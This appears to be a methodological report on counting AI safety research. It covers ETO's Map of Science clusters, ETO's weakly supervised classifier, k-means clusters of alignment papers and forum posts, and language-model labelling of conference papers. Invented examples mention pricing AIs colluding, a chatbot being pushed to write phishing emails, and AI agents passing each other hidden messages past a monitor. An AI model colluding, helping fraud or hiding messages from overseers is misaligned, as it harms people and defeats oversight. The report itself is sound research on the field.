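Four of the 18 clusters are the closest matches to the three robustness clusters and the larger interpretability cluster on the earlier list. None of the three reward learning clusters has its closest match among the 18. Those three are about learning goals from people, which no word in the framework's vocabulary covers. The 18 instead include clusters on algorithmic fairness, differential privacy (a method for protecting individuals' data), gender bias in language models and the spoofing of face recognition. Both studies come from CSET and use the same kind of map, so the changes in words and thresholds probably explain most of the difference.

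Toner and Acharya discarded cluster 86537 because they judged only about 15% of it relevant. They could identify no coherent theme in its papers, which covered interpretability, negotiation and English classes, among other topics. Its closest match in the new map, cluster 71862, is on Toney and Probasco's list as research on explaining the behavior of systems trained by reinforcement learning. Regrouping the papers may have produced a clearer theme, or the two teams may have judged similar papers differently.

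Toney and Probasco also provide good evidence on how keywords and clusters compare. They had earlier found that AI papers containing the word "safety" were often about something else, such as checking whether cyclists wear helmets. In the clusters where "safety" or "security" was the leading term, the most referenced papers were about the safety or security of AI systems, which suggests that grouping papers by citation had removed many false hits. But clustering detects concentrated topics more easily than scattered ones. AI papers containing "fairness" appeared in 958 clusters and those containing "safety" in 9,120, yet "safety" was the leading term in only one of the 18 clusters.

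The CSET figures also suggest that vocabulary changes in real papers, as it did in the invented corpus when "multi-agent" became fashionable. From about 2017 to 2021, the share of papers in the adversarial attack cluster that used one of the 13 terms rose from 25% to 57%. If the papers were about the same problems throughout, a search for those terms would have made the topic's growth look more than twice as large as it was. Some of the rise may reflect a real change in subject, if a larger share of the later papers dealt with defending systems rather than attacking them.

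The map labels five of the 18 clusters as social science. Judging by their key phrases, only the ones on algorithmic fairness and gender bias clearly concern effects on social groups, so the label is a poor guide to the amount of societal research. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reports that the 18 clusters held 29,858 articles from the latest five years. This is close to the roughly 30,000 safety articles that ETO's classifier found over a similar period, but the two definitions only partly overlap and the articles may not be the same.

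### The clusters ETO highlighted in 2024

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) filtered the map for especially prominent and fast-growing safety clusters. The highlighted clusters covered data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (recognizing inputs unlike those a model was trained on). Fairness and gender bias are partly societal subjects that Toner and Acharya's definition had left out. None of the highlighted clusters is about interacting AI systems, but filtering for prominence and growth would hide a small field even if it had its own cluster.

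ETO's related post, *Red-hot topics in AI research*, covers AI as a whole. It selects clusters with at least 2,000 articles from the past five years and a growth rate in the top tenth. Only 39 of the nearly 86,000 clusters then in the map met both conditions, and 21 of those were about AI. Under safety and security, the post lists clusters on gender bias in language models, the manipulation of face recognition and the leaking of training data. A separate group on society's response to AI includes AI lessons in schools and the use of AI in business. Both of these topics fit a broad definition of societal research, but neither has much to do with how institutions should handle dangerous systems, which was Critch's concern.

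### The map since 2025

In 2025 ETO changed its clustering method. Its *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that grouping by citations alone sometimes put articles on very different subjects together, so the new map also uses the similarity of titles and abstracts. A language model converts these into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts are alike. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the cluster dataset, the Leiden algorithm has a random element, so ETO ran it five times and ignored links between papers that shared a cluster in fewer than three runs. Fewer than 1% of articles now change clusters from one run to the next. The current map has nearly 92,000 clusters.

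ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* reports that a cluster named "Security and Safety of Language Models" has a growth rating of 99.97, meaning that it grew faster than 99.97% of all clusters. Another fast-growing cluster, on detecting AI-generated text, could count partly as misuse research, since people use such text for fraud and disinformation.

The map handles newer topics poorly because CSET defined its 2025 clusters using only articles more than 1,000 days old. The clusters therefore reflect research published up to about late 2022, and later papers join the existing cluster they are most strongly connected to. Most research on how language-model agents interact is newer than this cutoff, so it is probably in clusters that formed around older subjects.

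The map's filter for AI safety may miss such papers. It selects clusters in which at least 10% of recent articles are about safety, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the map. If a cluster of 3,000 recent papers on multi-agent learning contained 200 on safety, the share would be under 7% and the filter would leave out all 200. The map also shows research at a single point in time. It gives growth rates for today's clusters but does not record how topics split, merged or shifted, so it cannot show how the share of multi-agent or societal work has changed.

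## The Emerging Technology Observatory's trained classifier

Counting whole clusters easily misses safety papers that sit in clusters about other topics. ETO, which publishes the Map of Science, also runs the Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research trends that counts papers individually. The Almanac identifies safety papers with a classifier, a model that labels each paper "AI safety" or "not AI safety". ETO's estimate that safety makes up about 2% of AI research comes from this classifier.

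### Training on cheap labels

No authoritative list of safety papers existed, so ETO wrote its own definition of AI safety research, which CSET staff tested and revised over several rounds. According to ETO's documentation, staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked whether each was relevant to AI safety. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the articles and agreed with the first reader on 75% of them.

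Labelling many more articles by hand would have been slow, so ETO used weak supervision, which trains a model mostly on labels that are quick to produce but error-prone. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes the version ETO used, in which small programs called labelling functions produce the labels. Each function labels the documents it applies to and abstains on the rest. For instance, a function might mark any abstract that contains "adversarial example" as safety research.

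ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 and divided the collection into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%). Staff used the development set to write 83 labelling functions: 69 look for keywords, text patterns or publication dates, and 14 check whether an article belongs to a group of similar texts. ETO kept only functions with a precision of at least 74% on the development set. Because staff wrote the functions using that same set, some are probably less precise on new papers. The average article in the set received about five labels, and around a tenth of the articles received contradictory ones.

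A majority vote could settle the contradictions, but it would give a poor function as much weight as a good one. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, the paper ETO cites for its method, instead estimated each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree with each other. This works even when nobody knows the correct labels. In an invented example, three functions label every paper, make their mistakes independently, and are equally accurate on safety papers and other papers. If two of them are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

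agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With e = 2p − 1 for each function, this simplifies to:

2 × agreement − 1 = e₁ × e₂

Say the first and second functions agree on 74% of papers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so:

e₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

That makes e₁ 0.8, which means the first function is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 70% of the time, so the first should count for more when the functions disagree.

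The calculation goes wrong if functions make the same mistakes. A function for "adversarial example" and another for "adversarial attack" will often be wrong about the same papers, and their agreement will make both seem more accurate than they are. Ratner and colleagues' system therefore also estimates which functions are correlated.

ETO trained the final classifier, a logistic regression, on the combined "weak" labels, each a probability that an article is about safety. At least one labelling function applied to 99% of the articles in the development set, but a trained classifier can still improve on the functions because it can also pick up other words that tend to occur in safety abstracts. In Ratner and colleagues' tests, models trained this way came within 3.6% on average of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

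ETO ran the classifier on the English-language AI articles in its Merged Academic Corpus, which holds over 280 million scholarly articles of all kinds. A paper counts as AI safety only if a separate classifier has also marked it as AI. The corpus includes preprints, but it is drawn from scholarly databases, so it generally lacks work that appeared only on the Alignment Forum.

### Precision and recall

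On the validation set, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. If both figures held for the whole corpus, ETO's counts would be about 9% too high. A count of 30,000 articles would then correspond to about 27,500 articles actually about AI safety (30,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798).

There is good reason to doubt that these figures hold for AI research in general, because the validation set was very different. ETO had taken some of the articles from safety-related conferences and workshops. It also reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 76.3% for safety articles and 82.5% as an average over safety and other articles. All these numbers are consistent only if staff had labelled about 31% of the validation articles as safety research and the classifier wrongly marked about 13% of the others as safety research. If it made that mistake as often on AI papers in general,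 it would mark more than 13% of them as safety research, but it marks only 2% or 3%. The non-safety articles in the validation set must therefore have been unusually hard to tell apart from safety research.

This leaves the error rate on ordinary AI papers unknown, and small differences in that rate can greatly change the estimated share of safety papers. Suppose the classifier marks 2% of AI papers as safety research and finds 80% of the real safety papers. The true share is 2.5% if it never marks other papers by mistake, but about 1.3% if it wrongly marks 1% of them.

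The definition may be a bigger source of uncertainty than the model. By the same calculation, the classifier agreed with the staff's labels on about 85% of the validation articles, which is more often than two human readers agreed with each other. The two percentages come from different samples, but they suggest that people would still disagree about how to label many papers even if the model were much better.

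### About 30,000 articles, then 45,000, then 56,000

The Almanac has reported on three overlapping periods. For 2019–2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, which it says is 21% of all safety articles, and 6,772 with Chinese authors, or 12%. Both pairs of figures imply a total of about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's corresponding figures for AI as a whole imply about 1.85 million articles.

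| Period | Safety articles | Growth from first to last year | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (arithmetic) | – | about 3% (arithmetic) |

The increase from 2% to 3% is smaller than it looks. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, which makes the first share about 2.5%. The second was probably close to 3%. The 45,000 articles would be less than 2.5% of AI research only if there were more than 1.8 million AI articles in 2018–2023, about as many as ETO now finds for the later and busier period.

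Growth within a period is more informative than the change in these averages. From 2017 to 2022, safety research grew by 315% and AI research by 121%, so safety's share of each year's AI articles nearly doubled (4.15 ÷ 2.21 ≈ 1.88). The rounded figure of 2% is too coarse to show this. The most recent figures may still rise, since ETO warns that its data for the latest two years can be substantially incomplete.

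Comparing the editions by country is risky. ETO attributed 40% of the articles, or about 12,000, to American authors in its first edition and 30%, or about 13,500, in its next. The current count of 11,829 is lower than either, although American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. In 2025, ETO changed how it matches authors to organizations, which probably explains much of the drop.

### What the definition includes

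ETO defines AI safety research as work that aims to make AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This includes research on robustness, alignment with human values, explainability, unwanted bias, specific ways of implementing fairness, testing, and AI systems that coordinate with "humans or other non-AI agents". The definition is much broader than the scope of Toner and Acharya's count, which covered only three technical areas.

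ETO's coverage still has large gaps. It excludes research agendas, so *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe and colleagues), which argued that researchers neglected cooperation, would probably not count. Most work on protecting privacy in machine learning is also excluded, and annotators are told to leave out papers whose subject is unclear. Four invented abstracts show how these rules affect the topics that critics consider neglected.

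| Topic group | Invented abstract | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | Pricing systems from rival shops learn to keep prices high together. A new monitor detects this in most simulations. | Probably |
| Cooperative AI | Two AI negotiators with partly conflicting goals learn to reach deals that benefit both. They beat earlier systems on a bargaining benchmark. | Probably not |
| Misuse research | Volunteers try to make a commercial chatbot write phishing emails. A new training method makes it refuse most requests. | Yes |
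| Societal research | Competition leads AI companies to cut their testing short. A licensing law could remove the incentive. | Probably not |

The pricing paper's monitor helps it qualify as AI safety research, because monitoring is on ETO's list of included topics. ETO also assumes that developers don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn, so price-fixing would count as an adverse side effect. Without the monitor, the case would be less clear, because the list mentions coordination only with non-AI agents. An annotator could still accept the paper, since the list isn't exhaustive.

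The negotiators fall outside the coordination rule because both are AI systems. ETO also considers papers less likely to qualify if they rely on benchmark gains to show their value. If a person replaced one of the negotiators, the paper would have a much better chance of qualifying, although the bargaining problem would be the same. Cooperative AI includes both cases, so the definition covers only part of the field.

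The chatbot paper counts because the developer presumably doesn't want to help fraudsters. Misuse research fits less well when the criminal builds the system, because the system then does what its deployer intended. A paper on using AI to detect phishing emails probably wouldn't count, because ETO excludes the use of AI against problems that exist independently in other fields.

The licensing paper falls under ETO's rule on public policy, which makes such papers less likely to count even if they discuss AI safety, because they generally try to shape other people's incentives instead of dealing directly with how to build and deploy safer systems. Incentives are the core of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural risk. ETO also requires side effects to follow directly from a deployed system's actions, which excludes, for example, the possibility that AI might eventually destabilize some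 types of government. Some societal research does qualify, such as a study of how to train nurses to notice a diagnostic system's mistakes, or of a governance measure that directly affects how a system behaves in use.

### What 2% can show about neglected topics

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) took the 2% as a sign that safety gets little attention compared with AI as a whole. That is a fair reading if safety means roughly what ETO means by it, and the article noted that the definition was broad. It also acknowledged that 30,000 papers sounds like a lot for such a young technology.

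The total of 56,000 articles doesn't show how much research concerns multi-agent, cooperative, misuse or societal topics, because the classifier gives each paper a yes or no without a subdomain. Papers on fairness and explainability could account for most of the growth. The share doesn't set an upper limit for these topics either, because much cooperative and societal work, possibly including papers on licensing laws, falls outside ETO's definition of safety.

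Rare topics may also have lower recall than the overall 80%. If ETO split its hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, the development set contained about 420 of them, perhaps 130 on safety. A topic that made up 2% of those 130 would have had two or three examples, too few to write a good labelling function or test one. The classifier could still find such papers if they shared vocabulary with larger topics, but nobody has published a recall figure for multi-agent safety.

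ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced a separate page on autonomy, which includes multi-agent systems and has about 23,000 articles for 2019–2024. That number isn't a count of multi-agent safety research, because it also covers self-driving technology and papers don't have to be about safety to be included.

ETO acknowledges most of these limits. It calls its definition "broad by design" and warns readers with a narrower idea of safety that the numbers may describe a different body of research from the one they have in mind. It asks readers to treat all figures as estimates, since the classifier produces some false positives and other methods could give different results. ETO also notes that the Almanac omits unpublished research and articles without an English title or abstract, which particularly affects the figures for China.

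ETO's labels are more useful to other researchers than its totals. ETO publishes a file that shows whether the classifier marked each work in the open database OpenAlex as AI safety. Researchers could take a random sample of the marked papers, check the classifier's precision and sort the papers by topic. To find the negotiators and the licensing law, they would also have to search the papers the classifier rejected.

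## Text clusters of arXiv papers and Alignment Forum posts

ETO's classifier doesn't sort safety papers by topic, and its underlying database contains few Alignment Forum posts. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues had already addressed both gaps on a much smaller scale in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). They collected 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 forum posts, then used an algorithm to group them by the language of their titles and opening text. Because the algorithm wasn't given a list of topics, they hoped funders could compare its groups with hand-made overviews of the field and spot neglected areas.

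### Which papers and posts they collected

The list of arXiv papers began with *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Riedel and Deibel compiled in 2020. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if concern about such systems motivated it, and excluded any that researchers would probably have written without that concern. This rule excludes most work on adversarial examples, the subject of the largest cluster in Toner and Acharya's count. Kirchner and colleagues added papers from a newsletter, two other bibliographies and their own reading, and chose them strictly to limit false positives.

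The Alignment Forum data include every post up to March 21, 2022, except event announcements. All posts on the forum also appear on LessWrong, a larger discussion site. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, a post about how LessWrong should handle the growing number of AI posts, describes the forum as a place for especially good content rather than a complete list. AI posts that appeared only on LessWrong are missing from the clusters.

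Kirchner and colleagues also gathered blogs, interviews, wiki pages and 372 reports, but analyzed only the two largest sources, whose format was consistent enough for automated analysis. Leaving out the reports could undercount governance research, since policy institutes often publish their work as reports.

Between 2017 and 2022, the yearly number of items on the two platforms rose from fewer than 20 to over 400. Some of that growth occurred because the forum opened only in 2018. Earlier discussion often took place on blogs that the count excludes, such as MIRI's website, from which the team collected 479 articles.

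### Embedding, map and clusters

Kirchner and colleagues computed an embedding for each text with SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that turns a title and abstract into 768 numbers. Its developers trained it on scientific papers and their citations, so that a paper's embedding is closer to those of papers it cites than to those of papers it doesn't. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

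They used an algorithm called UMAP to draw the collection on a flat page. It links each text to its nearest neighbours in the 768 dimensions, then arranges all the texts on a plane so that linked texts stay close together. The map's axes have no meaning, and the distance between two far-apart groups is a poor guide to how different they are. The team set the number of neighbours to 250, which brings out the broad outline but obscures detail. If a topic has 96 texts, about 3% of the collection, each of them has only 95 possible neighbours on the same topic, so at least 155 of its 250 links must lead to texts about something else.

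The team grouped the texts before reducing them to two dimensions, so the map only illustrates the clusters. They confirmed this in a comment on *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the forum post that accompanied the paper, after a reader worried that two dimensions would lose important information. Their evidence was that the clusters overlap slightly on the map, which could not happen if the algorithm had used only the map's two coordinates.

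The grouping method, k-means, requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the texts and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its texts and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In this way it tries to make the following total as small as possible:

total = Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the k clusters and the second over the texts in cluster j. Each x is the list of numbers for one text, μⱼ is the average of all the lists in cluster j, and ‖x − μⱼ‖ is the distance between x and μⱼ. Every text ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it lies halfway between two.

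The smallest possible total falls as k rises and reaches zero when every text has its own cluster, so minimizing the total isn't enough to choose k. Kirchner and colleagues plotted the total for different values of k and looked for the "elbow", the point after which extra clusters reduce the total only slowly. They chose five clusters and concede that the choice is partly subjective.

### The five clusters

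| Cluster | Subject | Items | Share of 3,201 | Mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 30.9% | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Learning human preferences and respecting them | 670 | 20.9% | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 18.5% | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, typically trained by reward | 567 | 17.7% | arXiv |
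| AI governance | Political, economic, military and ethical sides of the transition to advanced AI | 383 | 12.0% | Alignment Forum |

The clusters contain 3,201 items, but the two sources together have only 2,845. Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the extra 356. According to *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), the notes published with the data, the clusters come from the March copy and the source counts describe the version released in June. This makes the gap harder to explain, since a later version should contain more posts. The March copy may have included duplicates that the team later removed. It may also have included a third source, the 372 reports, which would bring the total to 3,217, only 16 more than the clusters contain.

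If the extra items are spread evenly over the clusters, the governance share stays at 12%. If none of them is in the governance cluster, the governance share of the 2,845 rises to 13.5%. If many of them are governance reports, the true share for the two sources is well below 12%.

A larger uncertainty is what the governance cluster contains. The team named the clusters afterwards, by skimming articles and looking at who had written the most in each. An appendix keeps the name "governance" but uses different names for the other four clusters, such as "language modeling" for tool alignment. The governance cluster's most common words include "policy" and "governance", but also "researcher", "field", "project" and "progress", so it probably also holds posts about the state of alignment research. Unlike Toner and Acharya, Kirchner and colleagues don't report checking random samples from each cluster.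 The 12% is therefore a rough figure for governance in a loose sense. It still shows that people in the alignment community were writing about AI's political and institutional side by 2022, though they wrote more about each of the other four areas.

The largest cluster, alignment foundations, appears in the appendix as "agent foundations", the area Critch rated the most neglected in 2020. An area can be both the largest cluster and neglected, because Critch's ratings did not measure volume and a few people wrote much of this cluster. Its five most prolific authors have 444 items in total, up to 45% of the cluster (less if they wrote some together), compared with at most 18% for the top five in the governance cluster.

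A single person can therefore shift the shares noticeably. Stuart Armstrong, the most prolific author in the collection, wrote or co-wrote at least 239 of the 3,201 items. If his 154 items on foundations had been about governance instead, the governance share would have been 17%.

### Subject or style

The team found that theoretical research tended to appear on the forum and applied research on arXiv. This sounds plausible, since an experiment on a language model fits the format of a conference paper better than a half-finished argument about decision theory does. But part of the pattern could come from differences in style rather than subject. An abstract summarizes results in formal language, whereas the first paragraphs of a forum post may tell a story or answer another post. If SPECTER's numbers reflect that difference, k-means will partly group the texts by style.

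Kirchner and colleagues list formatting as a remaining bias, and the reader who asked about the two dimensions thought one was strongly correlated with style. Some authors publish the same work as both a post and a paper, so comparing the two versions could test whether style affects the clusters. If they often land in different clusters, style is the likely reason.

The style problem also affects the 12%. A governance paper in formal academic prose might land in an arXiv-heavy cluster, and an informal technical post might be grouped with governance.

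### How a 3% topic disappears

None of the five clusters is about interacting AI systems, but this is weak evidence of how much multi-agent work the corpus contains. An invented collection of 100 texts shows why. Four of its topics have 20 texts each, a fifth has 17, and multi-agent safety has 3. For simplicity, all texts on a topic sit at the same point on a line, and neighbouring topics are 10 units apart. The 17-text topic is second to last and multi-agent safety is last, so the multi-agent texts are as distinct from their neighbours as those of any other topic.

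With six topics and k = 5, two topics must share a cluster. If the multi-agent texts join the 17 next to them, the shared centre lies 1.5 units from the 17 and 8.5 units from the 3:

17 × 1.5² + 3 × 8.5² = 255

Keeping the multi-agent texts separate would mean merging two of the large topics. The lowest total from such a merger is about 919, reached by combining the 17 texts with a neighbouring 20. The clustering with the smallest total therefore groups the three multi-agent texts with the 17, where they make up 15% of a cluster of 20. A researcher who skims this cluster will almost certainly name it after the other 17.

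A sixth cluster would separate the multi-agent texts here, but it might not in real data, where large topics have internal divisions. Suppose one of the 20-text topics has two halves that are 8 units apart in some other direction. Each text is then 4 units from the topic's centre, so splitting the topic reduces the total squared distance by 20 × 4² = 320. Separating the multi-agent texts reduces it by only 255, so the sixth cluster would split the large topic instead. The elbow method has the same weakness, because isolating a small topic barely lowers the total.

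In the real collection, a 3% topic would have about 96 items, compared with 383 in the smallest cluster. Multi-agent work was probably also scattered across clusters, because researchers can study the same question in very different words. Kirchner and colleagues warn that similar wording within a cluster doesn't imply a shared method or research agenda either. A paper on an experiment in which two trained systems learn to collude would use words common in the agent alignment cluster, such as "reward", "policy" and "environment". A post on how two idealized agents should bargain would fit better in alignment foundations, whose frequent words include "player", "game" and "utility function". An article on an arms race between countries that deploy AI would probably count as governance.

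The published word lists don't show how much of this work there was. "Agent" occurred so often in all five clusters that the team removed it from the lists, and "game" could refer to game theory or to a video game a system learns to play.

The team cites Critch's essay, among other works, to show that no division of the field is generally accepted. His list of areas includes multi-agent reinforcement learning, which is not one of the five clusters. The team hoped that such discrepancies would point funders to neglected areas. This doesn't work for small topics, because k-means with five clusters would produce the same discrepancy whether a topic had 5 papers or 90.

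### The arXiv papers that seemed to vanish

In the original data, the number of alignment papers on arXiv dropped sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. The drop occurred because many of the bibliographies the team used dated from 2020 or earlier and had not been updated.

Riedel and Deibel's bibliography already showed a fall, from 73 technical papers by safety-focused organizations in 2019 to 50 in 2020. When other organizations were included, the fall was smaller, from 92 to 82, and blog posts rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel suspected that recent papers were harder to find because organizations had not yet reported them and review articles had not yet covered them. But the same delay should have affected the count of governance and strategy papers, which did not fall. They found no convincing explanation and warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from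 any of their data.

Missing papers distort the clusters' shares as well as the growth curve. Agent alignment and tool alignment appear mainly on arXiv, so an incomplete arXiv list makes their shares fall after 2019. The shares of the forum-heavy clusters, including governance, then rise even if nobody writes more about those topics.

To find the missing papers, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier on SPECTER embeddings to distinguish the alignment papers in their collection from 1,679 other arXiv papers that those papers cited. On papers held back for testing, it achieved an AUC of 0.75, which means that it gives a random alignment paper a higher score than a random paper from the cited group 75% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The task is hard because the two groups discuss similar subjects, and some of the cited papers may have been alignment research that the team's strict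 rules excluded. The classifier reliably rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics.

The team then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those above 75%. They chose the cutoff by looking at how forum posts scored and skimming papers. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had collected by hand. With these papers included, the drop after 2019 became a steep rise.

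The outdated bibliographies explain the drop well enough, but the size of the rise is much less certain. The team didn't report what fraction of the 4,621 papers were about alignment. They tested the classifier on alignment research, papers cited by that research, and physics papers, but the arXiv section also contains work on subjects such as planning and logic, which may resemble none of these. If the classifier wrongly accepted a fixed percentage of such papers, the number of false positives would grow with the section, and the curve would rise even if the amount of alignment research did not.

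Searching only the artificial intelligence section may also have missed societal work. Papers on governance fit naturally under "Computers and Society", where Kirchner and colleagues filed their own paper, and the search would find them only if they were also listed under artificial intelligence.

After adding the new papers, the team redrew the map and found the old clusters still in distinct regions, but they did not run k-means again. When a reader asked whether the clusters would change, the team replied that they might look slightly different. The change could be larger, since the new papers would make up 59% of the enlarged collection. If none of them were about governance, the governance cluster's share would fall from 12% to about 5%.

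### Finer clusters and larger collections

Later projects have divided forum posts more finely. *Interactive exploration of LessWrong and other large collections of documents* arranges 20,748 LessWrong articles in a tree of clusters and sub-clusters, which makes it easier to find a small topic inside a large one. Brooks and two colleagues grouped posts from the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 and 2025 separately into 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 clusters. None of these is the correct number, and a topic that is missing at 5 may well appear at 60. Both sites also cover subjects other than safety research. LessWrong has posts on many topics besides AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum a debate about animal welfare made "nematode" a more popular keyword than "existential risk" in July 2025.

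A yearly review of technical AI safety also combined papers and posts, but its researchers sorted them by hand. According to its *Methodology*, they gathered more than 3,000 links for the year to November 2025 from arXiv searches, the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and other lists. A language model filtered the links and suggested categories, but it made systematic omissions, so people went through the remaining links and reclassified them. The review includes about 800 of the links, under some 70 research agendas. The team also tried automated clustering and reports that "it wasn't very good".

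The review has 70 agendas, so a topic needs only about a dozen papers to be visible, and a paper can appear under more than one agenda. The 2025 edition has a new section called "Multi-agent First", which is weak evidence that multi-agent research had grown, because the whole review grew from about 300 links to 800 in a year. The team estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, so most of the added links must come from a more thorough search. The review deliberately leaves out misuse and governance, so it can't be used to estimate their share of research.

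Volunteers at the information site AI Safety Info have continued the 2022 collection. The published version of their *AI Alignment Research Dataset* has 14,271 documents, including arXiv papers, all the main safety blogs on the earlier list, video transcripts and selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone repeating the clustering could start there but would first have to remove material that isn't research, such as answers to beginners' questions. The volunteers also warn that the LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. Because they selected these posts, a change in a topic's share could reflect their choices rather than what people wrote.

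*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (Corm, 2026) describes a database that covers only papers. Corm, a former quantitative trader, built it in about a month to find relevant papers and datasets. Corm first asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find as many safety papers and existing lists of them as it could, which produced about 350 papers. Corm then collected every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000. Claude read, summarized and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

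The tags would allow a count by topic, but the way papers enter the database would bias that count. A study of collusion between pricing systems might cite mostly economists and only two of the starting papers, and so never reach Claude. If few of the 350 starting papers were on multi-agent safety, the database would probably include too few on it as well. Corm acknowledges the bias towards the starting papers and notes that posts and other work not on arXiv are underrepresented.

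Nobody has published an error rate for Claude's decisions about which papers belong in the database. Corm considers most of the papers insubstantial and advises readers not to put much weight on Claude's scores for novelty and usefulness. The database also probably misses more papers from 2020 and 2021 than from later years, so a yearly count based on it would overstate the field's growth. The 2022 study had the opposite problem, because its outdated bibliographies made arXiv output appear to shrink.

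## Language models that label conference papers

Corm's database grew from a list of known safety papers, so it can't show what share of AI research concerns safety. Two projects from 2026 avoided this problem by having a language model classify every paper that certain conferences accepted. In both, researchers wrote a prompt defining a few classes, and the model assigned each paper to one class based on its title and abstract. Each safety paper then received one main subdomain from a fixed list, such as interpretability or scalable oversight (supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors).

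Unlike ETO's classifier, this method needs no labelling functions or training set, and researchers can change the definition of safety by editing the prompt. Silva and Oduro (2026) chose a language model over keywords for *Whose Safety?* because it can use context to interpret ambiguous words such as "alignment".

The labels may be unstable, however. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences by clustering embeddings, then used ChatGPT to name the clusters. They chose this over asking a language model for each paper's topic, partly because such models struggle to classify topics consistently. A fixed list of labels probably helps, because the model can't give the same topic a new name, but a borderline paper could still get a different label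 on a second run.

Some papers also fit several labels but count toward only one. For instance, a paper on a monitor that catches AI agents passing each other hidden messages could go under multi-agent safety, monitoring, or scheming and deception.

### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker, described in the LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety, which concentrates on misalignment and the most capable systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class, assigned each of them to one of 17 subdomains, and scored how central safety was to the paper.

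The share of accepted papers about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, a 25-fold increase. A few labeling errors could change that multiple a lot because the 2019 share represents only nine papers. If the model missed another nine safety papers that year and made no other mistakes, the increase would be about 12-fold.

The creators adjusted the prompt to fit their own criteria but report no test of its accuracy. They publish the model's reasoning for every paper, which helps readers look for mistakes, though the reasoning can be plausible even when the label is wrong.

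They also searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, and had a language model verify each match. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. The search missed some links, but most of the growth apparently came from researchers outside the usual safety organizations. Many of these researchers may not share the concern about transformative AI that Riedel and Deibel required for their bibliography, so the Tracker is better understood as a count of papers on safety topics than of papers motivated by that concern. Its creators present it as a study of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, because it omits the preprints, workshop papers and blog posts where much safety work appears.

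### Silva and Oduro's two stages

To test their argument that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people, Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers with usable abstracts from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The conferences were the three in the Tracker, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on AI ethics.

They define AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because it matches the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. They put general reliability work in a separate class.

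One of their rules for borderline cases counts a paper on attacks against a narrow image classifier as reliability research, but a paper on attacks against a language model as safety research. When researchers who used to attack image classifiers turned to chatbots, their work moved into the safety class even if their methods stayed much the same. Some of the measured growth in safety research could therefore come from a change in which systems researchers attack.

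In the first of two stages, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash assigned each paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. The prompt included an instruction to choose safety or ethics in uncertain cases, because any paper dropped at this stage was excluded from the second. The model kept 8,374 papers, or 12.1% of the corpus, and labeled 3,172 of them as safety research.

In stage 2, a later version of the same model reread these papers with a prompt of about 4,100 words that included worked examples of difficult cases. It scored how central the class's concern was to each paper, giving 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal as important as the others and 3 for the main goal. The study dropped papers that scored 1 and assigned each of the remaining 2,182 safety papers to one of 19 main subdomains. Using the long prompt only in stage 2 cost about 81% less than using it for every paper.

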